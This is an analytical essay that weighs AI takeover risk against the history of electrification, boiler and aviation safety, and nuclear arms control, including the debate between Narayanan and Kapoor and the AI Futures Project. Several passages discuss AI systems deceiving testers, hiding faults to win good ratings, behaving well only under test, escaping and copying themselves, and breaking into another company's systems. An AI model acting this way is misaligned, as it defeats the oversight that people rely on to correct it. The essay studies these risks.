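David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, looked for electricity's effect in total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital used to produce it. In American manufacturing it grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups, which suggests a common cause. Electricity is one candidate, and the rising cost of labour is another. Mass immigration from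 Europe had ended, and real hourly wages in industry were 50 to 70% higher after 1920 than ten years earlier, so employers had a strong reason to use labour better.

Later research complicates this account. In *The sources of growth in a technologically progressive economy* (2019), Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer found that American productivity grew more slowly between 1899 and 1941 than economists had thought. In an earlier version, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *New results on total factor productivity and the import of creative destruction* (2017), they also rejected the idea that spillovers from great inventions such as electricity drove the growth.

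The delay is also disputed. *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) found that electricity brought "rapid and long-lasting" gains in output per worker. To isolate electricity's effect, the study compared places nearer to and farther from early hydroelectric plants, and industries that had used more or less energy before electrification. *Gains from Factory Electrification* (Damron, 2025) likewise found that North Carolina manufacturers that electrified pulled ahead of those that did not.

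Both accounts can be largely right. A factory that electrified could gain quickly, while the national average hardly moved because most factories had not yet electrified. National statistics can therefore make a technology look weak for decades, even while a few early adopters are already benefiting from it.

### AI as normal technology

In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor divide a technology's progress into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Innovation turns methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process through which use spreads, often after organisations, habits and laws have changed. They argue that each stage has its own speed limit.

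Invention slows down when researchers crowd around popular ideas, as AI researchers did when they neglected neural networks for decades. Innovation is slow wherever mistakes can do serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, mastered chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better cars gather better data, but the process took more than two decades because developers could not safely speed it up by putting thousands of cars that drove badly on the road.

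Adoption takes time because people have to learn what a tool is good for and change how they work. It is slowest where errors can kill, and past failures give hospitals and regulators good reason to be slow. For example, the health-software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, after it had done well in tests. In use it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results had depended partly on the doctors' own diagnoses.

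Many people who fear a takeover expect recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, and those systems do the next round of research faster. Narayanan and Kapoor replied most directly in a September 2025 post in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, where they said that many of the limits on AI's power are outside the AI systems, so a system cannot remove them by improving its own design. For example, a more capable system would still have to wait for the results of a clinical trial.

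Suppose that a new medicine needs *R* years of research, followed by *E* years of trials and approval. If AI makes the research *s* times faster, the medicine will take

*T* = *R*/*s* + *E*

years to reach patients. With four years of research and eight of trials, a tenfold speed-up shortens the wait from 12 years to 8.4, and no speed-up can bring it below eight.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power, by which they mean the ability to change one's surroundings. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they think people can prevent capable systems from gaining dangerous power. Organisations test a system on less important decisions before letting it make important ones. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them from the shop, its owners would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

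These trials would catch an obviously foolish system, but not one that behaved well only to gain trust. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already seen some deception in leading models. They call it "a mere engineering problem", though an important one, and expect AI to help people detect it.

They also make a more radical objection, that superintelligence as people usually describe it is an incoherent idea. They think AI should be compared with people who use AI, and they doubt that AI alone would be far better than such people at many real tasks, such as forecasting elections. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of specifying what AI systems should do and supervising them. But they admit that in chess a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine. The objection therefore depends on how many important tasks turn out to be like chess.

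In their September 2025 post, Narayanan and Kapoor say that their conclusions about the economy and about safety rest on largely different arguments, and that a reader could consistently accept one conclusion and not the other. Slow diffusion supports the conclusion about the economy. Their case for safety is mainly that people can control AI systems through measures such as audits, monitoring and restricted permissions, even without being sure of the systems' goals. A reader persuaded by the history of electricity that AI will transform the economy slowly still needs a separate reason to believe that people will keep control of it.

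### The dispute over who sets the pace

Scott Alexander and his colleagues replied in 2025 in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, published by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and soon produce superintelligence. The reply argues that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious users, but that the most aggressive ones will set the pace of adoption. For example, a doctor can type a treatment plan into ChatGPT without waiting for the hospital to buy anything. Alexander and his colleagues cite one study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

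Developers are not always cautious either. In July 2025, after an update, the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. Its developers briefly withdrew it, then restored it, and people went back to asking it factual questions.

The group also doubts that the limits on the speed of adoption are fixed. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, so self-driving cars may have needed two decades mainly because their software learned too little from each mile. This argument works well for driving but less well for medicine, where researchers must wait to see whether patients stay well.

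The most important part of the reply is that the users who matter in *AI 2027* are the AI companies themselves, the government and the armed forces. AI companies are skilled and lightly regulated, and they can use their newest models at once. If they built a superintelligence, they could use it to overcome other obstacles, for instance by influencing officials to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, but the AI Futures Project points out that the US Defense Department signed $800 million in contracts with four AI companies in 2025.

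Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer Alexander's response point by point because they felt it "mostly talks past us". Alexander treats self-improvement as the central question, whereas they think the external limits would hold with or without it. They also reject adoption figures like those for doctors and lawyers, because "deployment is not diffusion". Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but often for chores such as transcribing notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

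The two sides often answer different questions, but they also disagree about whether a company that had automated its own research could produce a system with dangerous power before outsiders reacted. In a footnote to the AI as Normal Technology post, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. It is hard to see why self-improvement would make the thesis more likely to be wrong if it left the external limits in place.

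By November 2026 they were giving self-improvement much more attention. With Rishi Bommasani they founded a research organisation called STABL, and the first question on its agenda is how to measure progress towards self-improvement. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think the pace of society's transformation will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change.

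Kapoor and colleagues sort opinions about AI by whether people take its potential seriously and whether they take the obstacles to its effects seriously. Many heads of AI companies take only the potential seriously. So do some of the industry's strongest critics, who focus on slowing AI down. People defending existing professions and rules see the obstacles clearly but want to preserve the status quo. Kapoor and colleagues want more people to take both the potential and the obstacles seriously.

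In Kapoor and colleagues' first tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents wrote. The researchers see a growing gap between such work and tasks with easily checked answers, on which AI has improved rapidly. However, AI systems that can't write a good paper unaided could still speed up a company's research a lot by writing code and running experiments while people choose the questions.

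They also want to remove some of the obstacles. For example, they hope to make drug testing faster, perhaps by replacing some experiments with computer simulations. This is sensible if the aim is to cure diseases sooner, but it means that *E* in the formula above depends partly on policy. People will feel more pressure to shorten *E* as AI becomes more useful.

### Trying AI and depending on it

AI had spread widely by late 2026. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September. In December, Fortune reported Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of American businesses used AI, including more than 60% of computing and publishing firms. Gallup found that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, though only 16% used it daily. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 37% of companies reported any effect from AI on operating profit, and that share had not grown.

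Most of these figures count people and firms that have tried AI, whether or not they depend on it. A factory with a motor on every machine would have stopped without electricity, but an employee who consults a chatbot a few times a year would barely notice if it disappeared. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but their use amounted to between 0.5 and 3.5% of working hours, according to a study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite.

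Hours of use can also understate a tool's importance. The AI Futures Project notes that people spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon and that an official could get a set of tariff rates from a chatbot in one session.

By a simple count, AI has spread faster than electric motors did. Motors made up less than 5% of factories' drive capacity 16 years after manufacturers first used them, while a quarter of American businesses were using AI about four years after ChatGPT appeared. But this comparison favors AI, because a firm can become a user by paying for a few subscriptions, whereas the figures for motors measure how much of the factories' machinery they could drive. The flat profit figures suggest that many companies have added AI without reorganizing their work, much as the first electrified mills installed motors but kept their old layouts. So far, Narayanan and Kapoor seem to be right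 about the economy as a whole.

### The adopters who matter for a takeover

General Electric was probably the first company to use grouped motors on a large scale, in its own works at Schenectady, New York. A company that makes a new technology has the equipment and expertise to adopt it early. AI companies are in the same position, but the work they can most easily hand over to AI includes their own research, so AI can help design better AI in a way that electric motors could not help design better motors.

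Slow adoption by hospitals, banks and factories delays AI's benefits, along with any harm those organisations would do by using it badly. But it may not delay a takeover, which might require only that a few developers use AI heavily in their own laboratories. *E* includes years of trials for a new medicine, but for a takeover it would include only the time a system needed to get what it lacked, such as computers, money or people willing to act for it, before anyone could stop it. Nobody knows how long that would take. Faster AI research would make little difference if it took decades, but if it took months, the history of factory electrification would be almost no guide to how much time people would have.

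Narayanan and Kapoor hold that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, rather than when they develop it. The incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 counts against this view, because OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during a test. But a break-in falls far short of lasting control over humanity, and Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power is a better argument. A highly capable system in a company's data centre would still have to overcome resistance from governments, banks and everyone else who did not want to lose control.

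Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay allows for some exceptions. A company that deploys AI might be so large that its failure "might take down civilization with it", and even an obscure user's AI agent might escape and copy itself. Narayanan and Kapoor would address the first danger by spreading power among more companies, and the second largely by strengthening whatever an escaped system might attack.

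But many organisations will be slow to adopt those defences. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that "motivated adversaries can train their own AI tools", so an attacker need not wait for organisations to adopt the technology. They conclude that defenders need powerful AI as well. Many of the defenders, though, are the same hospitals, utilities and government offices that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to adopt AI slowly. Their own example of an institution that is slow to change is air traffic control, which still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century. A misaligned system could use its newest abilities immediately, while the organisations trying to stop it might still be deciding whether to adopt older models.

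## Steam boilers and aircraft: safety learned from accidents

Engineers made steam boilers and airliners safe largely by trial and error, finding out why a design failed and then changing the design or the rules. Thousands of people died in the process. Optimists about AI often cite aircraft, because flying was once dangerous and is now the safest way to travel a long distance. But trial and error could work badly for decades when nobody knew why boilers burst, or when the people who knew had no power to act.

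### The steamboat laws

The boilers on early American steamboats were iron cylinders set over a fire. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) quotes an estimate that explosions killed about 3,270 people in the United States between 1816 and 1848. Most explosions happened at or near a dock. The pump that fed water to the boiler ran off the main drive shaft, so it stopped whenever the boat did, but the crew kept the fire burning to save time. The water level then fell until the fire was heating metal no longer covered by water, which weakened it.

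Crews knew from experience that low water in a boiler was dangerous, but not why. According to one popular theory, the water broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, and the hydrogen exploded. After an explosion killed some 60 people near Memphis in 1830, the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to investigate. Its team blew up boilers in a quarry and refuted the hydrogen theory, but the report had a print run of only 500, and few people on the rivers knew of it.

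Voulgaris reports in *From Steamboat Inspection Service to U.S. Coast Guard* that three steamboat explosions killed more than 300 people between April and June 1838. In July Congress passed the first federal safety law. It required boiler inspections twice a year but gave inspectors no criteria. Their only income was the $5 that the boat's owner paid for each inspection, so they had little reason to be strict, and even an honest inspector could not judge a boiler's strength by looking at it. The law also made an explosion evidence of negligence, but victims rarely sued, partly because many owners had too little money to pay damages. Langlois and colleagues found that the law had no measurable effect.

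A second law, in 1852, worked much better. The government paid the inspectors and let them order changes. Once a year they had to fill each boiler with water and pump it up to one and a half times its working pressure. Water barely compresses, so a weak boiler would leak or split instead of exploding. The law also required licences for engineers and pilots, and a locked safety valve that the crew could not tamper with to gain speed. The U.S. Congress denied papers to any passenger steamboat that did not comply.

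On the western rivers, explosions killed about 0.105 people per million person-miles in the five years to 1852 and about 0.028 in the next eight years, a fall of nearly three-quarters. But the explosion rate had already dropped by about 80% since the late 1820s, as mechanics improved the boilers and owners fitted separate pumps that kept running at the dock. Langlois and colleagues projected that earlier trend forward and estimated that explosions would have been about 2.7 times as frequent from 1853 to 1860 without the 1852 steamboat law. The estimated ratio had fallen to 1.7 by 1860, which suggests that the law partly brought forward improvements that would have come anyway.

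The rules also worked only as long as people enforced them. In April 1865 the steamboat *Sultana*, which could legally carry 376 passengers, took on more than 2,400 people. Its captain had refused to wait for a full boiler repair. The boilers exploded near Memphis, and at least 1,500 people died. In 1904 inspectors passed the excursion steamer *General Slocum* even though it lacked adequate firefighting equipment. A month later, a fire on board killed more than 1,000 people.

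### Boilers on land

The steamboat laws did not cover factories. According to insurance records in Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, 170 boilers exploded in the United States in 1880 and killed 259 people. In March 1905 a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and 58 people died. Massachusetts then adopted rules on boiler pressure, and in 1914 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers produced its first boiler code. The society's history, *The True Harnessing of Steam*, describes opposition from boiler makers and railway managers. One Philadelphia engineer denounced the code as propaganda for state control of boiler design.

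Engineers wrote the code, and 49 American states and every Canadian province have adopted parts of it in law, according to ASME. ACHR News reported in *Report Cites Causes of Boiler Accidents* that boilers and other pressure vessels killed nine Americans in 1998 and 21 in 1999. The population was then more than five times as large as in 1880.

Almost a century passed between the first deadly steamboat explosions and the 1914 code. The country could survive the delay because each explosion destroyed only one boat or one factory.

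### From one crash to a rule for every aircraft

Regulators must certify a new type of airliner before it can carry passengers. For any failure that would destroy the aircraft, the usual target is less than one occurrence in a billion flight hours. No manufacturer can fly a billion hours of tests, so engineers calculate the risk from the failure rates of the parts. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion:

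10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰

The calculation is wrong if a single fault can make both systems fail. Accidents have exposed many such faults, including one in the rudder of the Boeing 737.

In March 1991 a 737 rolled over and dived into the ground near Colorado Springs, killing all 25 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American accidents independently of the regulator and the airlines, studied the wreckage for 21 months without finding the cause. In September 1994 another 737 crashed in a similar way near Pittsburgh, and 132 people died. In June 1996 a third 737 rolled unexpectedly near Richmond, Virginia, but its pilots regained control and landed, so investigators could question the crew and examine an intact aircraft.

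The valve that controlled the rudder had two slides, so that one could still work if the other jammed. When investigators chilled a valve and injected hot hydraulic fluid, it jammed. They found that a jam could move the rudder opposite to the pilot's command and leave no trace in the wreckage. The safety board can recommend changes, but only the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), can order them. In 2002 the FAA gave airlines six years to fit a redesigned rudder control system to every 737. By then there had been two crashes and one near miss, the first of them 11 years earlier.

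People involved in a near miss survive to explain what happened, but they often have reasons to keep quiet. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and air traffic controllers, and the FAA generally does not penalise people who promptly report an unintentional violation.

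The death rate has fallen by roughly half every decade. The worldwide rates below are rounded and based on figures by the researchers Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra in MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*:

| Period | Deaths per 100 million boardings |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 286 |
| 1978–1987 | 133 |
| 1988–1997 | 77 |
| 1998–2007 | 37 |
| 2008–2017 | 13 |
| 2018–2022 | 7 |

Fatal accidents have become rarer too. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, reports one for every 5.6 million flights in 2021–2025, compared with one for every 3.5 million in 2012–2016. It counted eight fatal accidents in 2025, up from seven in 2024. The United Nations' aviation agency counted four, down from ten, according to Human Progress' *Global Airline Safety Improved as Accident Rates Fell in 2025*. With counts this small, one year's change is weak evidence of a trend.

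Better aircraft explain some of the improvement, but safety records differ widely between countries even though their airlines buy from the same few manufacturers. In the countries with the worst records, passengers were 36.5 times as likely to die per boarding in 2018–2022 as in the safest group. IATA found that governments had completed only 63% of accident reports for 2019–2023 in line with international rules. In Africa, which has the highest accident rate, the figure was 19%. Airlines cannot learn from unfinished reports, although poverty may account for both the missing reports and the crashes.

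### LeCun's turbojets

In May 2024 Yann LeCun compared urgent calls to work out how to control superintelligent AI to a hypothetical demand in 1925 to make transatlantic jet travel safe. He argued that nobody could have made jets safe before the turbojet was invented, and that engineers later did so through decades of careful refinement, without needing a magic recipe.

LeCun is right that it is hard to design safeguards for a machine that nobody knows how to build. But the refinement he describes included fatal accidents that engineers did not expect. The first jet airliner, the British de Havilland Comet, entered service in 1952. One broke up over the Mediterranean in January 1954. The airline grounded its Comets, engineers made changes to cover every cause they could think of, and flights resumed in March. A second Comet broke up two weeks later. The two crashes killed 56 people.

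Investigators then put a Comet's fuselage in a tank and pumped water in and out to imitate the pressure changes of repeated flights. The fuselage split from metal fatigue after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights. De Havilland had also tested for fatigue before the crashes, and its specimen had lasted more than 16,000 cycles. But that result was misleading, because the company had previously put the same specimen under extra-high pressure, which had accidentally strengthened the metal around its weak points.

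The Comet's designers could apply what they learned to the next model. LeCun's comparison therefore works well for AI faults that cause limited harm, but anyone who applies it to a takeover also has to explain why people could try again after the first serious failure.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX crashed twice despite decades of accumulated safety rules. To compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus, Boeing put larger engines on a design from the 1960s. The engines tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push it down again. The software relied on a single sensor, although the aircraft had two. Boeing did not class a malfunction as potentially catastrophic because it assumed pilots would recognise and correct it within seconds.

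The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. Late in development, Boeing made MCAS about four times as powerful, but key FAA officials did not know. Boeing also persuaded the agency to leave the software out of the pilots' manual. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the aircraft dived into the sea with 189 people on board. The FAA then estimated that without a software fix, the MAX might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on one. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed for much the same reason, killing 157 people.

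China grounded the MAX the next day and other countries followed. The FAA was among the last regulators to act. The aircraft stayed out of service in the United States for 20 months. MCAS now compares both sensors, activates only once for each event and cannot overpower the pilots, who must train for it in a simulator. Congress tightened the rules on delegated certification. Even so, in January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in mid-air because workers at Boeing had not refitted its bolts. Nobody died, but investigators again faulted the company and the FAA's oversight.

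The 737 MAX is a worrying precedent for relying on regulators to control AI. The FAA had far more experience with aircraft than any agency has with advanced AI, yet it still depended on the manufacturer to explain its new automation. The problem was corrected because investigators had flight recorders, foreign regulators could act without the FAA, airlines could ground the fleet, and MCAS did not resist the investigation.

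### Races to cut safety

Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if MAX pilots needed simulator training, so it had a strong motive to play down the new software. People who fear an AI takeover expect this kind of commercial pressure to be much stronger among AI companies, each of which may believe that a slower and more careful developer will lose.

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that races to cut corners on safety are "historically extremely common". They list early steamboats and aviation, along with mining, meatpacking and garment factories. Companies cut corners because other people bore the costs and customers could not easily judge safety. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the race ends once regulation makes companies bear those costs. Some steamboat owners even wanted the government to license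 engineers, perhaps because no owner could then save money by hiring unqualified ones.

Self-driving cars are their main modern example. Waymo, which they describe as cautious, became the leader in safety. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence to operate driverless cars in California after one of them dragged a pedestrian, and then closed. Uber sold its self-driving unit, which had a reputation for laxity. The sample is only four companies, including Tesla, but the explanation is plausible because when a car hits someone, the public can tell which company's car it was.

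Narayanan and Kapoor think social media companies, by contrast, neglected the harm their recommendation algorithms might do, while TikTok's success pushed rivals to rely on such algorithms more heavily. Regulators were slow to act. It is difficult to show that an algorithm caused a teenager's depression, and researchers still dispute how much harm there is. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media.

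A takeover might be easy to blame on a particular company, but only when it was too late to make the company pay. Even a working court could take no more than the company owns. To the world as a whole, a precaution is worth *r* × *p* × *L*, the share of the risk it removes times the probability and size of the loss. For a company with assets *A* that cares only about its own money, the value is at most

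*r* × *p* × min(*L*, *A*).

If an AI company is worth $1 trillion, cutting a 1% risk of takeover by a tenth is worth at most $1 billion to it, however many lives are at stake. The 1838 law had the same problem on a small scale because it relied on lawsuits against steamboat owners who could not pay. The 1852 law is a better model for AI because it required tests and licences before anyone came to harm.

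### Failures that stay hidden

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth considers when trial and error stops working. He agrees that people are good at solving problems this way, and thinks they will probably survive if they can see the problems in AI and keep working on them. So if AI does kill everyone, it will most likely be because trial and error broke down, and Wentworth wants safety researchers to concentrate on how that could happen. His argument is about research priorities and does not by itself show that a breakdown is likely.

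A sudden jump in AI's abilities could cause an accident, but so could a fault that nobody notices. Suppose a system has 100 faults, testers can see 80 of them, and developers fix half of the remaining visible faults in each round of testing. After five rounds, 2.5 visible faults remain on average. The testers' count has fallen by 97%, but all 20 hidden faults are still there and make up 89% of the total.

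Wentworth's more troubling point is that training can reward a system for hiding its faults. Developers often train AI by having people rate its outputs, and the ratings depend on what the raters notice. In an early OpenAI experiment, people judged videos of a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to grasp it. In the example above, if a quarter of the fixes only conceal a fault, about 42 faults remain after five rounds instead of 22.5, but the testers' results look the same.

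Optimists reply that good tests can expose hidden faults before they do any damage. The water-pressure test found weak boilers that looked sound, and the tank at Farnborough revealed in weeks the fault that had destroyed Comets over the Mediterranean. AI developers have some advantages over boiler inspectors. They can run a system thousands of times in simulated situations where it would gain from misbehaving, and Narayanan and Kapoor point out that developers can examine its internal workings. Even if people get only one critical try, they can learn a great deal from experiments beforehand.

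The reply is strongest for systems that people can already control. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, a response to Wentworth, explores whether developers could start with a moderately powerful AI that accepts correction in familiar situations and carefully improve it until it accepts correction everywhere. Its author still thinks trying to build a superintelligence of this kind would be reckless and would probably fail. Testers also have to think of the right situations to test. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the developers of Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, which behaved bizarrely in long conversations, evidently had not expected conversations of more than a few turns.

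Volkswagen's diesel cars are a precedent for machines that behave well only under test. The company programmed about 11 million of them to recognise the standard emissions test and pollute less while it lasted. Researchers in West Virginia discovered the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads, and the company admitted the deception in 2015. Optimists can fairly claim this as a success for independent testing. But the cars' software followed fixed rules and could not adapt when researchers changed the test. To catch an AI system that could adapt, testers would need situations it could not tell apart from real use, or a reliable way to read its intentions from its internal workings.

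## Nuclear weapons: eighty years without nuclear war

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. This is probably the best precedent for the view that people can handle a danger even when they might not recover from a single failure. Boiler makers and aircraft designers could learn from accidents because each accident was small, but governments could not learn to avoid a large nuclear war by trial and error.

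### What governments achieved

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the weapons they inherited from the Soviet Union. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. *Divisions Among Nuclear States Mar NPT Meeting* (Kuramitsu, Shetty and Kimball, 2025) gives the number of members as 191. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to check that countries are not diverting material from civilian plants to bombs.

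The world had about 70,000 warheads at the peak in 1986. By January 2026 it had 12,187, according to SIPRI (2026), a Swedish institute that studies armaments. But the total is still falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling warheads they had already retired (Kristensen and Korda 2026, *World nuclear forces*). The number available for use rose by about 130 in a year, to 9,745, though part of the rise comes from a new estimate of Russia's forces. More than 2,000 warheads are on missiles at high alert.

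New START, the last agreement limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, and the public lost its only official figures on those forces. President Trump had turned down a Russian offer to keep respecting the limits while the two sides negotiated, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Trump, Putin and Xi met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen on 19 November. They declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but no arms negotiations had begun.

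Other parts of the system are also weakening. The NPT's 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* quotes the conference's president calling this "disastrous for this regime". A treaty banning all nuclear tests has 179 ratifications but is still not in force after 30 years, and the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) reports doubts about whether the big powers will keep up their voluntary pause in testing. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in the name of non-proliferation, and SIPRI says the attacks ended the IAEA's continuous monitoring there.

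None of this has led to nuclear war so far. But the nuclear powers have made no progress on disarmament for more than 15 years, whereas governments tightened the ozone treaty over time. Anyone who counts nuclear arms control as a solved problem has to explain why it still needs so much maintenance and why governments are doing so little of it.

### The Baruch Plan

The most ambitious attempt to control the bomb failed almost at once. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to consider international control. Two years later an American committee proposed a world authority that would control uranium and run every dangerous nuclear plant. The financier Bernard Baruch presented a version of this plan to the United Nations in June 1946. His version added penalties that no country could veto and let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet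 Union wanted the Americans to give up the bombs first. The talks stalled, and in August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. In one of them, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) blame the plan's failure on the developing Cold War, fears for national sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. They also see some hope in the episode, because for a few years after 1944 influential people seriously considered giving up a monopoly on the world's most powerful weapon, an idea that would normally have seemed naive.

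Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), also in Hatz's review, conclude that Soviet leaders saw the Baruch Plan as a way to make American dominance permanent. They think the NPT succeeded two decades later because by then each superpower could destroy the other, and both benefited from keeping nuclear weapons from everyone else.

If that is right, governments failed to control the bomb before it spread to a rival, then had about twenty years to negotiate something weaker. They could use those years because people remained in charge of the weapons throughout. If a similar failure with AI led to a takeover, nobody could negotiate a weaker treaty afterward.

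Secrecy did not delay rivals much either. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade colleagues to hold back their papers on nuclear fission. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* describes how Soviet physicists noticed that an American journal was printing fewer of them, took this as confirmation that a bomb was possible, and pressed Moscow to act. Soviet spies later infiltrated the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb. The philosopher Toby Ord (2022), whose study Hatz discusses, expects ideas to leak from AI developers at a similar rate even if they match the Manhattan Project's security. A leading developer that planned to leave safety work until just before building a very powerful system would then have little time for it, because rivals would be close behind.

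### Submarine B-59

On 1 October 1962 four Soviet diesel submarines left for Cuba, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. The US Navy did not know about the torpedoes. According to the National Security Archive (2012), a Washington research group that publishes declassified documents, the captains had oral instructions to use the torpedoes if an American attack breached the hull. During the Cuban Missile Crisis later that month, American ships hunted the submarines and dropped small explosive charges as a signal to surface. The US government had described the signal to Moscow, but the captains later said that the message never reached them.

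In the popular version of what followed, Valentin Savitsky, the captain of submarine B-59, concluded while submerged that war had begun and wanted to fire. Three officers had to agree, and only Vasily Arkhipov refused. "A guy named Arkhipov saved the world," the archive's director said in 2002, according to *Papers* in the Lawrence Journal-World.

The story comes largely from Vadim Orlov, who led the submarine's radio-intercept team. Mozgovoi's book *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* includes Orlov's recollection that Savitsky ordered the torpedo made ready and shouted, "We're going to blast them now!" In Orlov's account, which does not describe a vote, Savitsky then calmed down, consulted Arkhipov and a political officer, and decided to surface.

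The National Security Archive (2022) later gave a different account. B-59 surfaced on the night of 27 October because its batteries had run down. Savitsky and Arkhipov climbed to the conning tower and met searchlights, gunfire from aircraft 20 to 30 metres overhead, and destroyers cutting across their path. Savitsky thought the Americans were attacking. He called for an urgent dive and the nuclear torpedo, but a signals officer with his equipment was blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were only signalling and called Savitsky back. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

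The evidence is thinnest on the most important point. Savitsky died before the story came out. Arkhipov's only known public account, from 1997, mentions neither the order nor his part in stopping it. He says only that a captain in that position might have dived instinctively and then believed he was at war. None of the other witnesses saw what happened on the tower. Peace News reports that the historian Serhii Plokhy used the memories of two other crew members, who agree with Orlov that Savitsky gave the order before the submarine surfaced.

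Savitsky very probably did call for the torpedo, but nobody knows how close he came to firing it, and a crowded stairway may have done as much as Arkhipov's judgement to prevent a launch. The submarine commanders tried to suppress the story for almost 40 years, so the world learned nothing from it in that time. In aviation, by contrast, a pilot who reports a near miss can help to change the rules for everyone.

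### False alarms in 1979 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at the American air-defence headquarters in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack because somebody had fed a training scenario into the live warning system. Officers checked with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected nothing, and ended the alert within minutes.

The best-known false alarm was Soviet. Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre for a new network of warning satellites when the system reported one American missile launch and then four more. The superpowers were on bad terms, since a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner carrying 269 people less than four weeks earlier. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. He later explained that a real attack would hardly begin with only five missiles, that he did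 not trust the new system, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on high clouds for the flames of rocket engines.

Petrov had no authority to launch anything, though journalists and film-makers have called him the man who saved the world. In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations said that neither superpower would have based a decision to use nuclear weapons on a single source of data. Russia had an interest in saying so, but Pavel Podvig, an independent specialist on its nuclear forces, also doubts that a satellite alarm alone would have led to a launch. Petrov probably stopped a mistake that others would still have had chances to stop. But they would have been frightened, with only a few minutes to decide, so his judgement may have mattered a great deal.

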